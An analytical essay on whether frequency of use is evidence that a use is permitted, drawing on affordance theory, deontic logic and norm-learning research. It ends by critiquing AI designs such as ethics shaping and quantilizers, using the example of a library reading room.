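# Frequency of use as evidence of permission, and where it fails

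## What an object allows, what it is for, and what is permitted

Frequency of use is how often people use an object in a particular way, such as how many of a building's visitors sit on its front steps or leave by its side door. People regularly sit on chairs, walk through doors and leave the fire alarm alone, and much of this regularity comes from rules that nearly everyone knows. Someone who does not know the rules, such as a small child, a foreign visitor or a household robot, can still see the regularity and may infer from it that what many people do is presumably allowed and what nobody does is presumably forbidden. Judging that inference requires separating meanings that ordinary speech runs together. "You can sit there" may mean that the ledge will hold you, that it is meant as a seat, or that you are allowed to sit on it.

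### A library reading room

In the reading room of an imagined public library, thirty-nine ordinary chairs stand around the tables, and any reader may sit on them. A fortieth chair, identical to the rest, has a card on it marked "reserved". The librarian sits for most of the day on a chair behind the desk, which readers may not use. Anyone may leave by the emergency exit at the far end of the room in an emergency, but hardly anyone ever has. The library forbids sitting on the stone steps up to its entrance, but people sit there on most dry days.

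A newcomer who knows nothing about libraries watches the room and the steps for a few weeks and takes notes, but never sees a list of rules.

### Affordances and conventional uses

An object's "affordances" are what it physically allows. The psychologist James J. Gibson defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. The definition is in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. In one of his examples, a surface supports an animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. If it is also knee-high, it affords sitting, whether it is part of a ledge or a couch and whatever its colour. These measurements are relative to the body, since a child's knees are lower than an adult's. Warren tested this in 1984, in the first published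 experiment specifically on affordances, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. He asked people whether they could climb stairs of various heights. They judged correctly, and their answers varied with the length of their legs.

By Gibson's test, the ordinary chairs, the reserved chair and the librarian's chair all allow an adult to sit, and so do the steps if they are deep and high enough. The card on the reserved chair does not change this.

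Affordances also don't depend on what people want. In the encyclopedia's example, an apple affords eating to a person who isn't hungry, but never to a cat. A single object also has many affordances. Gibson pointed out that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob. A person can crawl under a chair. A newcomer given a full list of the reading room's affordances would therefore learn little about what people do there, and less about what they are allowed to do.

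An affordance is, roughly, what an object makes physically possible for a given agent. That definition is enough for discussing permission, though psychologists still disagree about what an affordance is. Some take it to be a disposition of the object, as fragility is a disposition of glass, and others a relation between the animal and its surroundings. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a rereading of the chapter on a psychology blog, attributes some of the disagreement to Gibson's method of piling up examples without settling on one definition. Commenters on the post disagree about whether a possibility that nobody could perceive counts as an affordance.

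One of Gibson's own examples does not fit that rough version well. He wrote that a postbox affords letter-mailing "to a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system". An envelope fits through the slot anywhere, but putting it there mails a letter only where there is a postal system. Critics objected that someone unfamiliar with postal systems could not learn what the box was for by looking at it. In *Canonical affordances in context*, Costall (2012) agreed with them about the postbox and argued that the confusion came from failing to distinguish affordances in general from "canonical affordances", the established and widely agreed meanings that things have in use, above all things that people have made. A chair is for sitting on even when nobody is using it or someone is standing on it to change a light bulb. This meaning does not depend on any particular person, which is why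 it is natural to say "one sits on chairs".

Conventional use is a plainer name for the same thing. It is the use that a community recognises an object as being for, whether or not anyone is using it that way at the moment. Costall added that newcomers typically learn conventional uses rather than invent them, and seldom learn them from the object alone, because its use belongs to a practice that involves other objects and people. He described archaeology students who excavated the camping ground of the Roskilde rock festival and found plenty of used condoms and beer cans, a few food wrappers and a single hash pipe. The students suggested that archaeologists digging there in a thousand years might conclude that the festival-goers drank far more than they ate. They were most struck by finding no trace of the music, which was the reason everything else was there.

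Costall calls canonical affordances "normative", meaning that there is a right answer to what a chair is for. The term does not imply that you may sit on a particular chair. The librarian's chair is for sitting on, just like the other forty, whether or not visitors may use it. Someone who stands on a chair to change a bulb is using it for something it is not for, but has probably broken no rule.

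### Permission and prohibition

The standard account of permission comes from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963). The chapter deals with prescriptions, the norms that someone issues to someone. Commands are about what ought to be done, permissions about what may be done, and prohibitions about what must not be done. Commands and prohibitions can each be restated as the other, since commanding someone to shut the door is the same as forbidding them to leave it open.

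Logicians write this compactly. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), OB p means "it is obligatory that p", and the other two notions follow from it by definition:

- p is impermissible when its opposite is obligatory: IM p = OB ¬p
- p is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory: PE p = ¬OB ¬p

Let p be "a reader sits on the steps". Then the library's prohibition is the obligation that no reader sit there.

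The entry also compares permission with possibility. If p is true, then p is possible, but it doesn't follow that p is permissible, because people do forbidden things. A single observation in the newcomer's notebook is therefore enough to establish an affordance. If one person has sat on the steps, the steps afford sitting to someone of that build. But no number of observations entails that sitting there is permitted. They can at most be evidence that it is.

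Calling something "permitted" also leaves out details. Von Wright held that a full statement of a prescription includes its character (ought, may or must not), its content, the conditions under which it applies, the authority behind it, the subjects it addresses and the occasions it covers. In the reading room, the authority is the library, the content is sitting on the chairs, the subjects are readers and the occasions are the opening hours. A change in any of these may change whether the act is permitted. A rule can address a single named person or everyone who fits a description, as in his example "Children under 12 must not work the lift", and it can hold for one afternoon or indefinitely.

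Many acts fall under no rule, and von Wright distinguished two kinds of permission to account for them. An act is weakly permitted if it is not forbidden. It is strongly permitted if it is not forbidden and some norm also covers it, which roughly means that the authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. Readers have strong permission to sit on the ordinary chairs because the library has decided that they may. Hanging a wet coat on the back of one is at most weakly permitted, because nobody has considered whether readers may do it. A strong permission need not involve a separate decision for each case, because it can also follow from other norms that the authority has issued. If the library permits readers to use every ordinary chair, it has permitted them to use the one by the radiator, even if nobody considered that chair individually.

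In earlier work, von Wright had himself treated permission as merely the absence of a prohibition. He gave up this view because no authority can list every possible act. New kinds of act keep appearing as skills and institutions change, and a lawgiver can hardly have permitted something that did not yet exist. Some systems of rules cover these acts with a further rule that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Von Wright called a system closed if every act is either forbidden or permitted, and open if some acts are neither. In an open system, the absence of a rule about wet coats does not amount to permission.

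Strong permissions also come in grades. An authority that permits something at least commits to tolerating it. If it also forbids others to interfere, the holder has what von Wright called a right, and if it commands others to make the act possible, the holder has what he called a claim. For example, a library might tolerate readers who nap, forbid anyone to wake them, or order the staff to find them a sofa.

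The usage of these terms has changed since 1963. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, notes that definitions vary, and that scholars now often treat a strong permission as an exception to a prohibition. His main concern is what weak permission means when two rules conflict. In 2019 the Italian government banned the rescue ship Sea Watch 3 from rescuing migrants in a zone off its coast, while maritime law obliged any nearby vessel to help one in distress. On one reading, the conflict blocks every conclusion, so no weak permission follows. On another, neither obligation has been established, so the ship was weakly permitted not to assist. The choice matters because, on Governatori's account, maritime law requires a vessel that is permitted not to assist to alert the authorities and keep clear. He proves that several standard methods of automated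 reasoning cannot produce the second reading. It can therefore be hard to establish that an act is not forbidden even with all the rules available, and the newcomer in the library has none of them.

A sanctioned use is simply a permitted one, whether the permission is weak or strong.

### What people do and what people approve of

The norms in a reading room include both rules issued by an authority and readers' informal opinions of one another's conduct. Social psychologists divide informal norms into two kinds, following *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. The paper notes that the two are easy to confuse because what people approve of is often what they typically do.

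Their experiments on littering separated public disapproval of littering from evidence of what other people do. In the first, they either littered the floor of a hospital car park heavily or cleaned it, and put a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car. They then watched from hiding to see what 139 returning visitors did with the handbills. When the floor was littered, 41% dropped the handbill, compared with 11% when it was clean. Public disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both cases, but the evidence of what other people did there was different.

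A later experiment began by accident when wind blew the rubbish against a wall in a neat line, as if someone had swept it, and almost nobody added to it. Cialdini and colleagues then repeated the set-up with the litter either scattered or swept into three piles. When an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill, 45% of visitors littered among scattered rubbish and 18% near the piles. When the accomplice merely walked past, the figures were 33% and 29%, too close to count as a difference. The piles contained as much litter as the scattered floor, so the visitors who held back seem to have responded to a sign that somebody disapproved. But the comparison with the dropped handbill rests on only 59 people, and the psychologists conceded that visitors may just have disliked a person who litters in front of swept piles.

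According to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, a replication published in 2021 again found that the state of the surroundings influenced littering. But in the replication even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop their own, whereas in the 1990 work people littered less when the floor had one conspicuous piece, a watermelon rind, than when it was clean.

An injunctive norm is what people approve of, whereas a prohibition, like any prescription, needs an authority to issue it. The library could forbid whispering even if every reader thinks it harmless, or permit eating oranges even if every reader detests it.

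Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a system that learns norms and records how common a behaviour is separately from whether it is permitted. Each norm has entries for the behaviour, its context, its frequency (from "never" to "continuously") and its normative status (obligatory, optional or impermissible, or a combination of these). Either the frequency or the status can stay blank when the other is filled in. Olson and Forbus reject an earlier definition that counts something as a norm only if enough people both follow it and demand that others follow it. That definition excludes rules that people widely insist on but widely break. Their example is cheating, which is common but which few people would call permissible.

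### The appeal of counting

Even with these distinctions available, counting what people do is an attractive way to learn what is permitted, because behaviour is plentiful and easy to record. A camera over the reading-room door could log thousands of comings, goings and sittings in a month without taking up the librarian's time.

Rules are much harder to find. Most are unwritten, and the written ones leave out what readers are expected to know already, such as what a library is. Olson and Forbus argue that writing out the rest by hand for a machine is not feasible because norms vary too much with time and context. If von Wright is right that there is no complete inventory of acts, the authority can't be expected to supply the full list either. Cialdini and colleagues also note that copying what most others do is a short cut that usually lets a person choose efficiently and well.

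So the newcomer counts uses, and after a few weeks has a tally for each of the forty ordinary-looking chairs, the librarian's chair, the steps and the emergency exit. The question is whether the newcomer can learn from these tallies which uses are permitted, and to whom, given whatever assumptions are needed to infer rules from counts.

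## How counts of use become a judgement of permission

Suppose a newcomer to a reading room spends a few weeks counting the readers who sit in each chair. Before using these counts to judge whether sitting in a chair is permitted, the newcomer must decide which acts count as the same use and whose acts to include, and estimate how often people had the chance to sit there but did not.

### Setting up the count

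"Using the chair" is too broad a description of the act, because it covers both sitting on the chair and standing on it to reach a shelf, and a library may well permit sitting while forbidding standing. The newcomer also has to choose a reference class, which is the group of people, objects or occasions to count over. A wide class gives more data, since one chair might yield ten observations in a day and all forty might yield four hundred. But as von Wright pointed out, a rule has its own content, subjects and occasions. A tally is a good guide to the rule only if it covers roughly the same ones, and the newcomer has to guess what they are.

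The next step is to divide the number of uses by the number of opportunities. An opportunity is any occasion when someone could have made that use, whether or not they did. Ten people sitting on the steps is a high rate of use if twelve people passed, but a low one if two thousand did.

Opportunities are harder to observe than uses. The next reader has no opportunity to use an occupied chair, and someone who has come only to return a book may not be looking for a seat. The newcomer can count that person or leave them out, but must then estimate demand for the same group. Four friends who sit down together are closer to one observation than to four, because people copy each other. In Cialdini's car park study, visitors dropped more handbills where others had already littered.

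The simplest way to use the resulting rate is to set a threshold and treat any use above it as permitted. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier method of this kind, which counts a behaviour as a norm if it is more prevalent than the alternative in the same context. Choosing the threshold is difficult. If readers take a particular chair on only four of every ten occasions when it is free, a threshold of one half would class the chair as forbidden.

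### Updating the odds

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a principled place for the threshold. Let d be the demand for a use, meaning the share of opportunities on which people would make it if it were permitted. Let c be the compliance rate, meaning the share of people wanting a forbidden use who refrain because it is forbidden. A permitted use then occurs at rate d. A forbidden use occurs only when someone wants it and ignores the rule, so its rate is

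v = d(1 − c)

The odds of permission are the probability that the use is permitted divided by the probability that it is forbidden. Each observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the use is permitted than if it is forbidden:

- each use multiplies the odds by d/v = 1/(1 − c)
- each unused opportunity multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − v)

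Cranefield and colleagues built the same idea into a simulation of travellers moving between points on a network. Each traveller first decides whether to comply with the norms. Those who comply choose among the routes that break no norm, and the rest choose among all routes. Only non-compliers use a forbidden route, so if a proportion c of travellers comply, its share of the traffic is 1 − c times what it would be if none did.

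For an ordinary chair in the reading room, suppose that d = 0.4 and c = 0.95. Readers would take the chair on four of every ten opportunities, and if the library forbade it, 95% of those who wanted it would stay off. Then v = 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Each use multiplies the odds of permission by 0.4/0.02 = 20, and each unused opportunity multiplies them by 0.6/0.98, or about 0.61. Starting from even odds, ten opportunities lead to these results:

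| Uses in ten opportunities | Odds of permission | Probability of permission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0074 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 19% |
| 2 | 7.9 | 89% |
| 3 | 258 | 99.6% |
| 4 | about 8,400 | 99.99% |

One use outweighs six unused opportunities, so the evidence favours permission once readers take the chair on more than about 14% of opportunities. If demand for some other use is only 4% and compliance is the same, this threshold falls to about 1.3%, so no single threshold works for chairs, doors and fire alarms.

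The result also depends on the starting odds. A newcomer who believes that libraries forbid only one act in a hundred starts at 99 to 1 in favour of permission, and after ten unused opportunities still gives permission a probability of about 42%, compared with 0.7% from an even start. Cranefield and colleagues could treat their starting odds as unimportant because they only wanted to rank possible norms, whereas someone deciding whether to sit down needs the probability itself.

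A tally of uses also leaves out how onlookers responded. Cranefield and colleagues multiply the odds of permission a second time, according to whether the use drew a penalty, such as an angry gesture. In their experiments, onlookers notice 99% of violations and penalise 99% of those they notice, and 1% of all steps draw a penalty for no good reason. With those settings, a use is about fifty times as likely to go unpenalised if it is permitted as if it is forbidden, and about a hundred times as likely to be penalised if it is forbidden as if it is permitted. Combined with the chair's factor of 20, an unpenalised sitting raises the odds of permission about a thousandfold, while a penalised one cuts them to about a fifth. Few real places are watched so closely, and if the librarian penalises only one violation in twenty, the absence of a penalty raises the odds by about 5%.

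Artificial agents can have all this evidence and still learn little from it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in simulated cafés, shops and other places, each governed by a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. Forbidden moves are physically possible but bring a visible penalty. After 200 steps among agents who already knew the norm, the best model, Claude Opus 5, completed new tasks without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when told the norm, so most of its difficulty was in inferring the norm.

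The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It observed 173 unpenalised moves that contradicted this, but revised the belief only after it received a penalty itself. Even if only half the community would obey such a rule, each of those moves should have doubled the odds that coming close was permitted.

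### Low demand or a prohibition

Suppose that people sit on a certain ledge on 2% of opportunities. Sitting there could be permitted, with only 2% wanting to (d = 0.02). It could also be prohibited, with 40% wanting to and the prohibition stopping 95% of them, or with 4% wanting to and the prohibition stopping half. The expected rate is exactly 2% in all three cases, so any sequence of uses and unused opportunities is equally probable under each. Watching for another year would give the newcomer a more precise estimate of the rate but leave them just as unsure of the reason for it.

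The same holds for many other rates. A prohibition with compliance c can account for an observed rate r if demand is r/(1 − c). This fails only when r/(1 − c) exceeds 1, since people cannot want a use on more than 100% of opportunities. So a newcomer who is certain that at least 95% of people would obey a prohibition can conclude, without knowing the demand, that any use occurring on more than 5% of opportunities is permitted. If the use is rarer than that, the newcomer cannot tell from the rate alone whether it is permitted.

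Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what an agent wants from what it does, has a similar problem. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a given pattern of behaviour can be optimal for infinitely many sets of wants. In the most trivial case the agent wants nothing, so every behaviour is equally good. They therefore take the wants as given and look for behaviour that those wants predict but that never occurs.

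The method assumes that people usually choose the routes that suit them best but sometimes choose worse ones, and it assigns each possible route a probability on that basis. Prohibiting some routes raises the probabilities of the rest, because they must still add up to one. If the prohibited routes would have attracted a share m of the traffic, each route that people actually took becomes 1/(1 − m) times as probable. The method picks the prohibition that rules out the largest share of expected traffic without ruling out any route that someone took.

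This is the calculation for an unused chair with compliance set to 100%. If m = 0.4 and ten people all take other routes, the observations are (1/0.6)¹⁰, or about 165, times as probable with the prohibition as without it. Because the algorithm assumes perfect compliance, a single violation can prevent it from detecting a rule. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that it can learn a prohibition only if all the demonstrations respect it, and they leave relaxing that requirement to future work.

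They also show one way to find out what people want. They learned people's preferred routes from recordings of them crossing an empty space, then inferred the position of a new obstacle from the routes people stopped taking. The newcomer could compare how many people sit on the library steps now with records from before the prohibition, or with counts at a similar building without the rule. Both comparisons assume that people want to sit equally often in the two cases. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that an observer with no other information may have to assume that others are like itself. That assumption is reasonable for a visitor from the next town, but less so for a household robot that never needs to sit.

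### The four assumptions

Counting uses is a sound way to judge permission if most people obey prohibitions, the observer knows how much people want to use the object, and the same rules apply to all objects of the same type and to everyone who might use them.

A use is more informative when compliance is high. At 95% compliance, each use multiplies the odds of permission by 20, at 80% by 5 and at 50% by 2. If nobody obeys, the multiplier is 1, and the tally contains no information about permission. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) build an assumption of high compliance into their learning agents, which look for norms that everyone breaks at most a small fraction of the time. They argue that this assumption can sustain itself, because agents who believe in a norm follow it, and their behaviour makes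 the norm easy for newcomers to learn.

Cranefield and colleagues tested how well their method works when compliance falls. In one set of runs, an observer watched twenty journeys and then planned its own. About 65% of its planned journeys obeyed the real norms when travellers broke those norms 1% of the time, and 62% did when travellers broke them 60% of the time. Two earlier methods, one relying on penalties and the other on general compliance, did far worse and forbade almost everything.

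The new method's steadiness is less impressive than it looks, because in the 1% case, 63% of the observer's journeys already obeyed the norms after it had watched a single journey. From the nineteen further observations, it mainly learned which routes it was avoiding needlessly, and the share of permitted routes it recognised rose from 43% to 96%. The observer could also see penalties in all these runs, so the figures do not show that counting alone works when violations are widespread. The assumption of high compliance fails for acts that are both common and forbidden, like sitting on the library steps.

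An observer needs to know how often people would want a use before treating non-use as evidence that it is prohibited. If people would take a chair on 40% of opportunities, two unused opportunities more than halve the odds of permission. If they would want a use on only 1% of opportunities, halving the odds takes 73 unused opportunities. An observer who puts demand at 40% when it is really 1% will therefore tend to mistake rare but permitted uses, such as leaving by an emergency exit, for prohibited ones.

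If the newcomer treats objects of a type as alike, they can pool the records of all the chairs. When each of the thirty-nine ordinary chairs has had ten opportunities for use, the newcomer doesn't need a long record for the one by the radiator. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can propose a ban either on every place with some feature or on one place alone. One observed visit to any place with the feature rules out the general ban, but a ban on a single place may remain possible. A count that pools all forty identical chairs cannot make that distinction, so the reserved chair's record is lost in the average.

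Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that ordinary people assume norms are shared but desires vary from person to person. A stranger's behaviour is then evidence about the norms that apply to everyone, but not about anyone else's desires. They gave 200 American participants two short illustrated stories, one about returning a tray in a restaurant and the other about dropping paper in the street. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist after a character broke it, and more likely again after a bystander then asked the character to put things right.

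Tan and Ong compared these judgements with several models. Models that included both norms and desires correlated with the judgements at between 0.83 and 0.98, while a model with norms alone correlated at only 0.38 for the trays and 0.46 for the litter. The evidence for including norms as well as desires comes mostly from the litter story, where a model with desires alone correlated at 0.77. For the trays, the desires-only model did as well as one of the models that included both. The participants also judged a norm that the experimenters had already stated, after seeing one person act, so the study supports the idea of shared rules more than it supports counting. Rules are not always shared, and a newcomer who watches the librarian sit behind the desk all day learns little about whether readers may sit there.

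### When to act and when to ask

A probability of permission does not by itself tell the newcomer whether to sit down. That also depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of making the use if it is permitted, and L the loss from making it if it is forbidden, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability of permission, acting gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average when

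pB > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L/(L + B)

If the newcomer's loss from sitting on a forbidden chair is four times the benefit of sitting on a permitted one, the threshold is 80%. With the figures for the ordinary chair, it would take at least two uses in ten opportunities to reach that threshold. If the loss is ninety-nine times the benefit, as it might be for a door that sets off an alarm, the threshold is 99%.

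Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease when no further test is available. Pauker and Kassirer published it in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This equals H/(H + B), which is L/(L + B) with H in place of L.

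Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula is valid only if the probability and the stakes are independent, since otherwise the same consideration is counted twice. A newcomer makes that mistake by setting L low because the chair is probably free to use. L is the loss if the use is forbidden, however unlikely that is. Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that the threshold depends on how the decision-maker weighs harm against benefit. In the reading room, much of the harm may fall on someone else, such as the person for whom the library reserved the seat, and a newcomer who ignores that person will set the threshold too low.

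Oldenburg and Tan's agents face the same choice, but they track the probability that a norm exists rather than the probability that an act is permitted. One version of their agent obeys any norm whose probability reaches a fixed threshold. To match the calculation above, that threshold would have to be B/(L + B), or 20% in the example of the chair. A second version picks a set of norms at random, in proportion to how probable it thinks they are, follows them for a while and then picks again. This leads the agent to try things out, which helps when it is very unsure, but it will sometimes do things that are probably forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that the fixed threshold may suit cases where violations have serious consequences.

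Instead of guessing, the newcomer could ask the librarian. Suppose that asking costs q, in time or embarrassment, and that the answer is always right. The newcomer who asks sits down only if the answer is yes, which is worth pB − q on average. Asking beats simply sitting down when (1 − p)L > q, and it beats staying away when pB > q. So it is best to ask when

q/B < p < 1 − q/L

With B = 1, L = 4 and q = 0.1, the newcomer should ask whenever the probability of permission is between 10% and 97.5%. After ten opportunities, the newcomer should leave the chair alone if it was never used, ask if it was used once or twice, and sit down if it was used three or more times. An answer is worth most at the action threshold of 80%, where sitting and staying away are equally good. It is worth 0.8 there, so if q is higher than that, the newcomer should never ask.

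In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) found the same pattern for doctors who can also order a test. A doctor should withhold treatment below one probability of disease, treat without testing above a higher one, and order the test only between the two. A National Academies text on the threshold model explains that a test is useful only if its result can move the probability across the treatment threshold. In its example, the probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, and many physicians would not think that difference worth the test.

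Asking another reader has the same weakness. Suppose readers answer correctly nine times out of ten. After three uses in ten opportunities, the odds of permission are 258 to 1. A "no" from another reader would divide them by nine, leaving the probability at nearly 97%, still well above 80%. The newcomer would sit down whatever the reader said, so there is no point in asking. After two uses, a "no" would lower the probability to 47%, so asking would be worthwhile.

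The librarian's answer also differs from a medical test in that a librarian with the authority to decide can make a use permitted by saying yes, whereas a test does not give the patient the disease. If nobody has ever considered whether readers may hang wet coats on the chairs, counting how often they do it will not reveal a strong permission, but asking the librarian once might create one.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh hold that an agent acting for someone should change only those features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. In effect, a count of past use would have to establish permission with certainty, which no count can do. The agent must therefore ask the user, but an agent that asked about every chair, door and lamp would be of little use. In a companion paper, *Querying to Find a Safe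 Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they look for a way for the agent to ask about as few potential side effects as possible before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

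## Artificial agents that treat common human behaviour as acceptable

An agent that follows common human behaviour does not have to ask before using every chair, door and lamp. Researchers proposed two designs of this kind in the 2010s. In ethics shaping, a program that is learning a task loses points for acts that people hardly ever choose. A quantilizer picks at random from the more useful part of a list of acts people might do. Both designs use the rate of an act instead of estimating the probability that it is permitted, so both depend on how well people obey rules and how much they want to do the act.

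### Ethics shaping

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and the agent ignores whatever the reward leaves out. A robot rewarded only for bringing a drug quickly may learn to rob the pharmacy. Wu and Lin (2018) give this example in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* and argue that listing every such wrong, with a penalty for each, would take a lot of work, if it is possible at all.

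Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically, whatever they are trying to do. For a shopping robot, a designer could record people wandering around any commercial district, which is much easier than recording people who are good at the robot's exact task. Wu and Lin want those people to have many different goals. This partly solves the problem of unknown demand, because if people avoid an act on every sort of errand, it is less likely that they avoid it only because it doesn't suit their errand.

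The method first turns the recordings into a "human policy". A policy gives, for each situation that an agent can tell apart, the probability of each available act. Wu and Lin do not simply take the share of people who chose each act. They borrow a formula that treats every recorded choice as a vote for the best act in that situation, and assumes that each vote is right with probability C. If n people chose one act and m people chose another, the human policy makes the first act more probable than the second by a factor of

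(C/(1 − C))ⁿ⁻ᵐ

Wu and Lin set C at 0.95, so each extra vote multiplies the ratio by 19. If twelve people turned left at some spot and ten turned right, the human policy turns left with a probability of 99.7%, even though only 55% of the people did.

The method then compares the agent's policy with the human one by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

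D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all available acts x. The fraction is a likelihood ratio, so the divergence is the average strength of the evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that an act drawn from P came from P. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Suppose an agent steps over a sleeping dog 90% of the time and otherwise walks round it, while people step over it 5% of the time. The agent's divergence from people is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. People's divergence from the agent is about 2.0, so the order matters.

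The reward for each act then changes as follows:

- The agent loses cₙ × D if it is more likely than people to choose the act, and the human policy gives the act a probability below τn, a threshold close to zero.
- The agent gains cₚ × D if it is less likely than people to choose the act, and the human policy gives the act a probability above τp, a high threshold.
- In all other cases the reward stays as it was.

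The designer chooses the weights cₙ and cₚ. As the agent's policy approaches the human one, D shrinks, and so do the adjustments. Wu and Lin also suggest updating the counts as new recordings arrive, so that the penalties stop if people abandon a norm.

Wu and Lin tried ethics shaping in three simulations. In the first, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid to fetch milk from the opposite corner. It receives 20 points for reaching the milk and loses one for any other move, so 48,620 routes of 18 steps are equally good. The room also contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts a crying baby and hurts a quiet one, but neither affects the task's reward. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than it did without it, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people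 did. Wu and Lin attribute this to reinforcement learning's ability to plan ahead, since the simulated people responded only to babies next to them.

In the second simulation, a car overtakes slower traffic on a road where wounded cats lie in some of the lanes. The reward penalises collisions with other cars and favours driving straight, but hitting a cat does not affect it. Ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit, without a significant change in collisions with other cars. The third simulation replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia, whom the car can rescue by driving through their position. The shaped agent rescued many more of them than the unshaped agent and had about as many collisions, but scored slightly worse on the driving task.

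None of the "human" data came from people. In the grid test, Wu and Lin generated it from random walks that avoided quiet babies and went to adjacent crying ones, each with a probability of 0.95, so compliance was 95% by design. Without the rule, the walkers would often have disturbed quiet babies, because an aimless walker with four possible moves steps onto a given neighbouring square about a quarter of the time. For the second simulation, Wu and Lin wrote trajectories that spared the cats first and avoided collisions second, with some randomness added. The same rules applied to the walkers and the robot. Wu and Lin thus built nearly ideal conditions for learning rules from counts into the data, and did not test their central assumption that real people mostly behave ethically.

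### The library steps and the emergency exit

Suppose a designer uses ethics shaping to train a library's delivery robot, with recordings of visitors as the human data. Of 100 people who pause at the entrance steps on dry days, 60 sit down, although the library forbids it, and 40 remain standing. Sitting is then 19²⁰ times as probable as standing under the human policy, so its probability is above any possible τp. Because the robot has no reason of its own to sit, it earns a bonus for sitting down and learns to commit a common violation.

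If 40 people sit on the steps and 60 stand, the robot receives a penalty for sitting there. The library would want this penalty, but the same calculation also penalises sitting on an ordinary chair if readers use it only four times in every ten opportunities. With enough recordings, Wu and Lin's formula gives almost no probability to anything except the most common act in each situation.

A designer could use plain shares in the human policy instead. A share of 40% would lie between the two thresholds, so the robot could sit on either the chair or the steps without any adjustment to its reward. It would no longer receive a penalty for the permitted use, but it still could not distinguish that use from the forbidden one. With plain shares, however, an act that nobody in the recordings chose has a share of zero, and an agent with any chance of choosing it has an infinite divergence from the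 human policy.

Suppose that 1,000 people leave the library by the main door and nobody leaves by the emergency exit. On either calculation, the human policy gives the exit a probability of zero or very nearly zero. If a fire blocks the main door and the robot heads for the exit, it incurs a penalty for a use that the library permits. The designer could include "the alarm is ringing" in the robot's description of its situation, so that ordinary days no longer count against the exit. But if the recordings contain no fires, they provide no data for that situation. Wu and Lin's formula then gives each of two doors a probability of one half, which triggers neither a penalty nor a bonus. Recording people with varied goals would not help, because hardly any of them would have been in a fire.

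### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between imitating people and pursuing a goal without limit. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes how it works. The designer starts with a distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction q. It imitates people when q = 1, and its choice approaches the best action a person might conceivably take as q shrinks.

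A quantilizer discards every action outside the top fraction q and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q so that they add up to one. If people take action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer therefore takes it with probability at most D(a)/q (Carey, 2019, *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*). Expected cost is the sum of each action's cost times its probability, so if no cost is negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the human one.

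With q = 0.1, a quantilizer does anything at most ten times as often as people do. If people prop open the emergency exit on 0.1% of occasions, the quantilizer does so on at most 1%. If people do it on 5% of occasions, the limit is 50%. If 30% of people sit on the forbidden steps, the limit is 300%, which has no effect. If sitting there also serves the agent's goal better than anything else people do, the quantilizer sits every time, because the whole top tenth consists of sitting.

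The same limit applies to rare acts that are permitted, because it depends only on how often people do something. If people leave by the emergency exit on 0.1% of occasions, the quantilizer does so on at most 1%, even when that is the most useful thing it could do. If people never use that exit, the quantilizer won't use it either.

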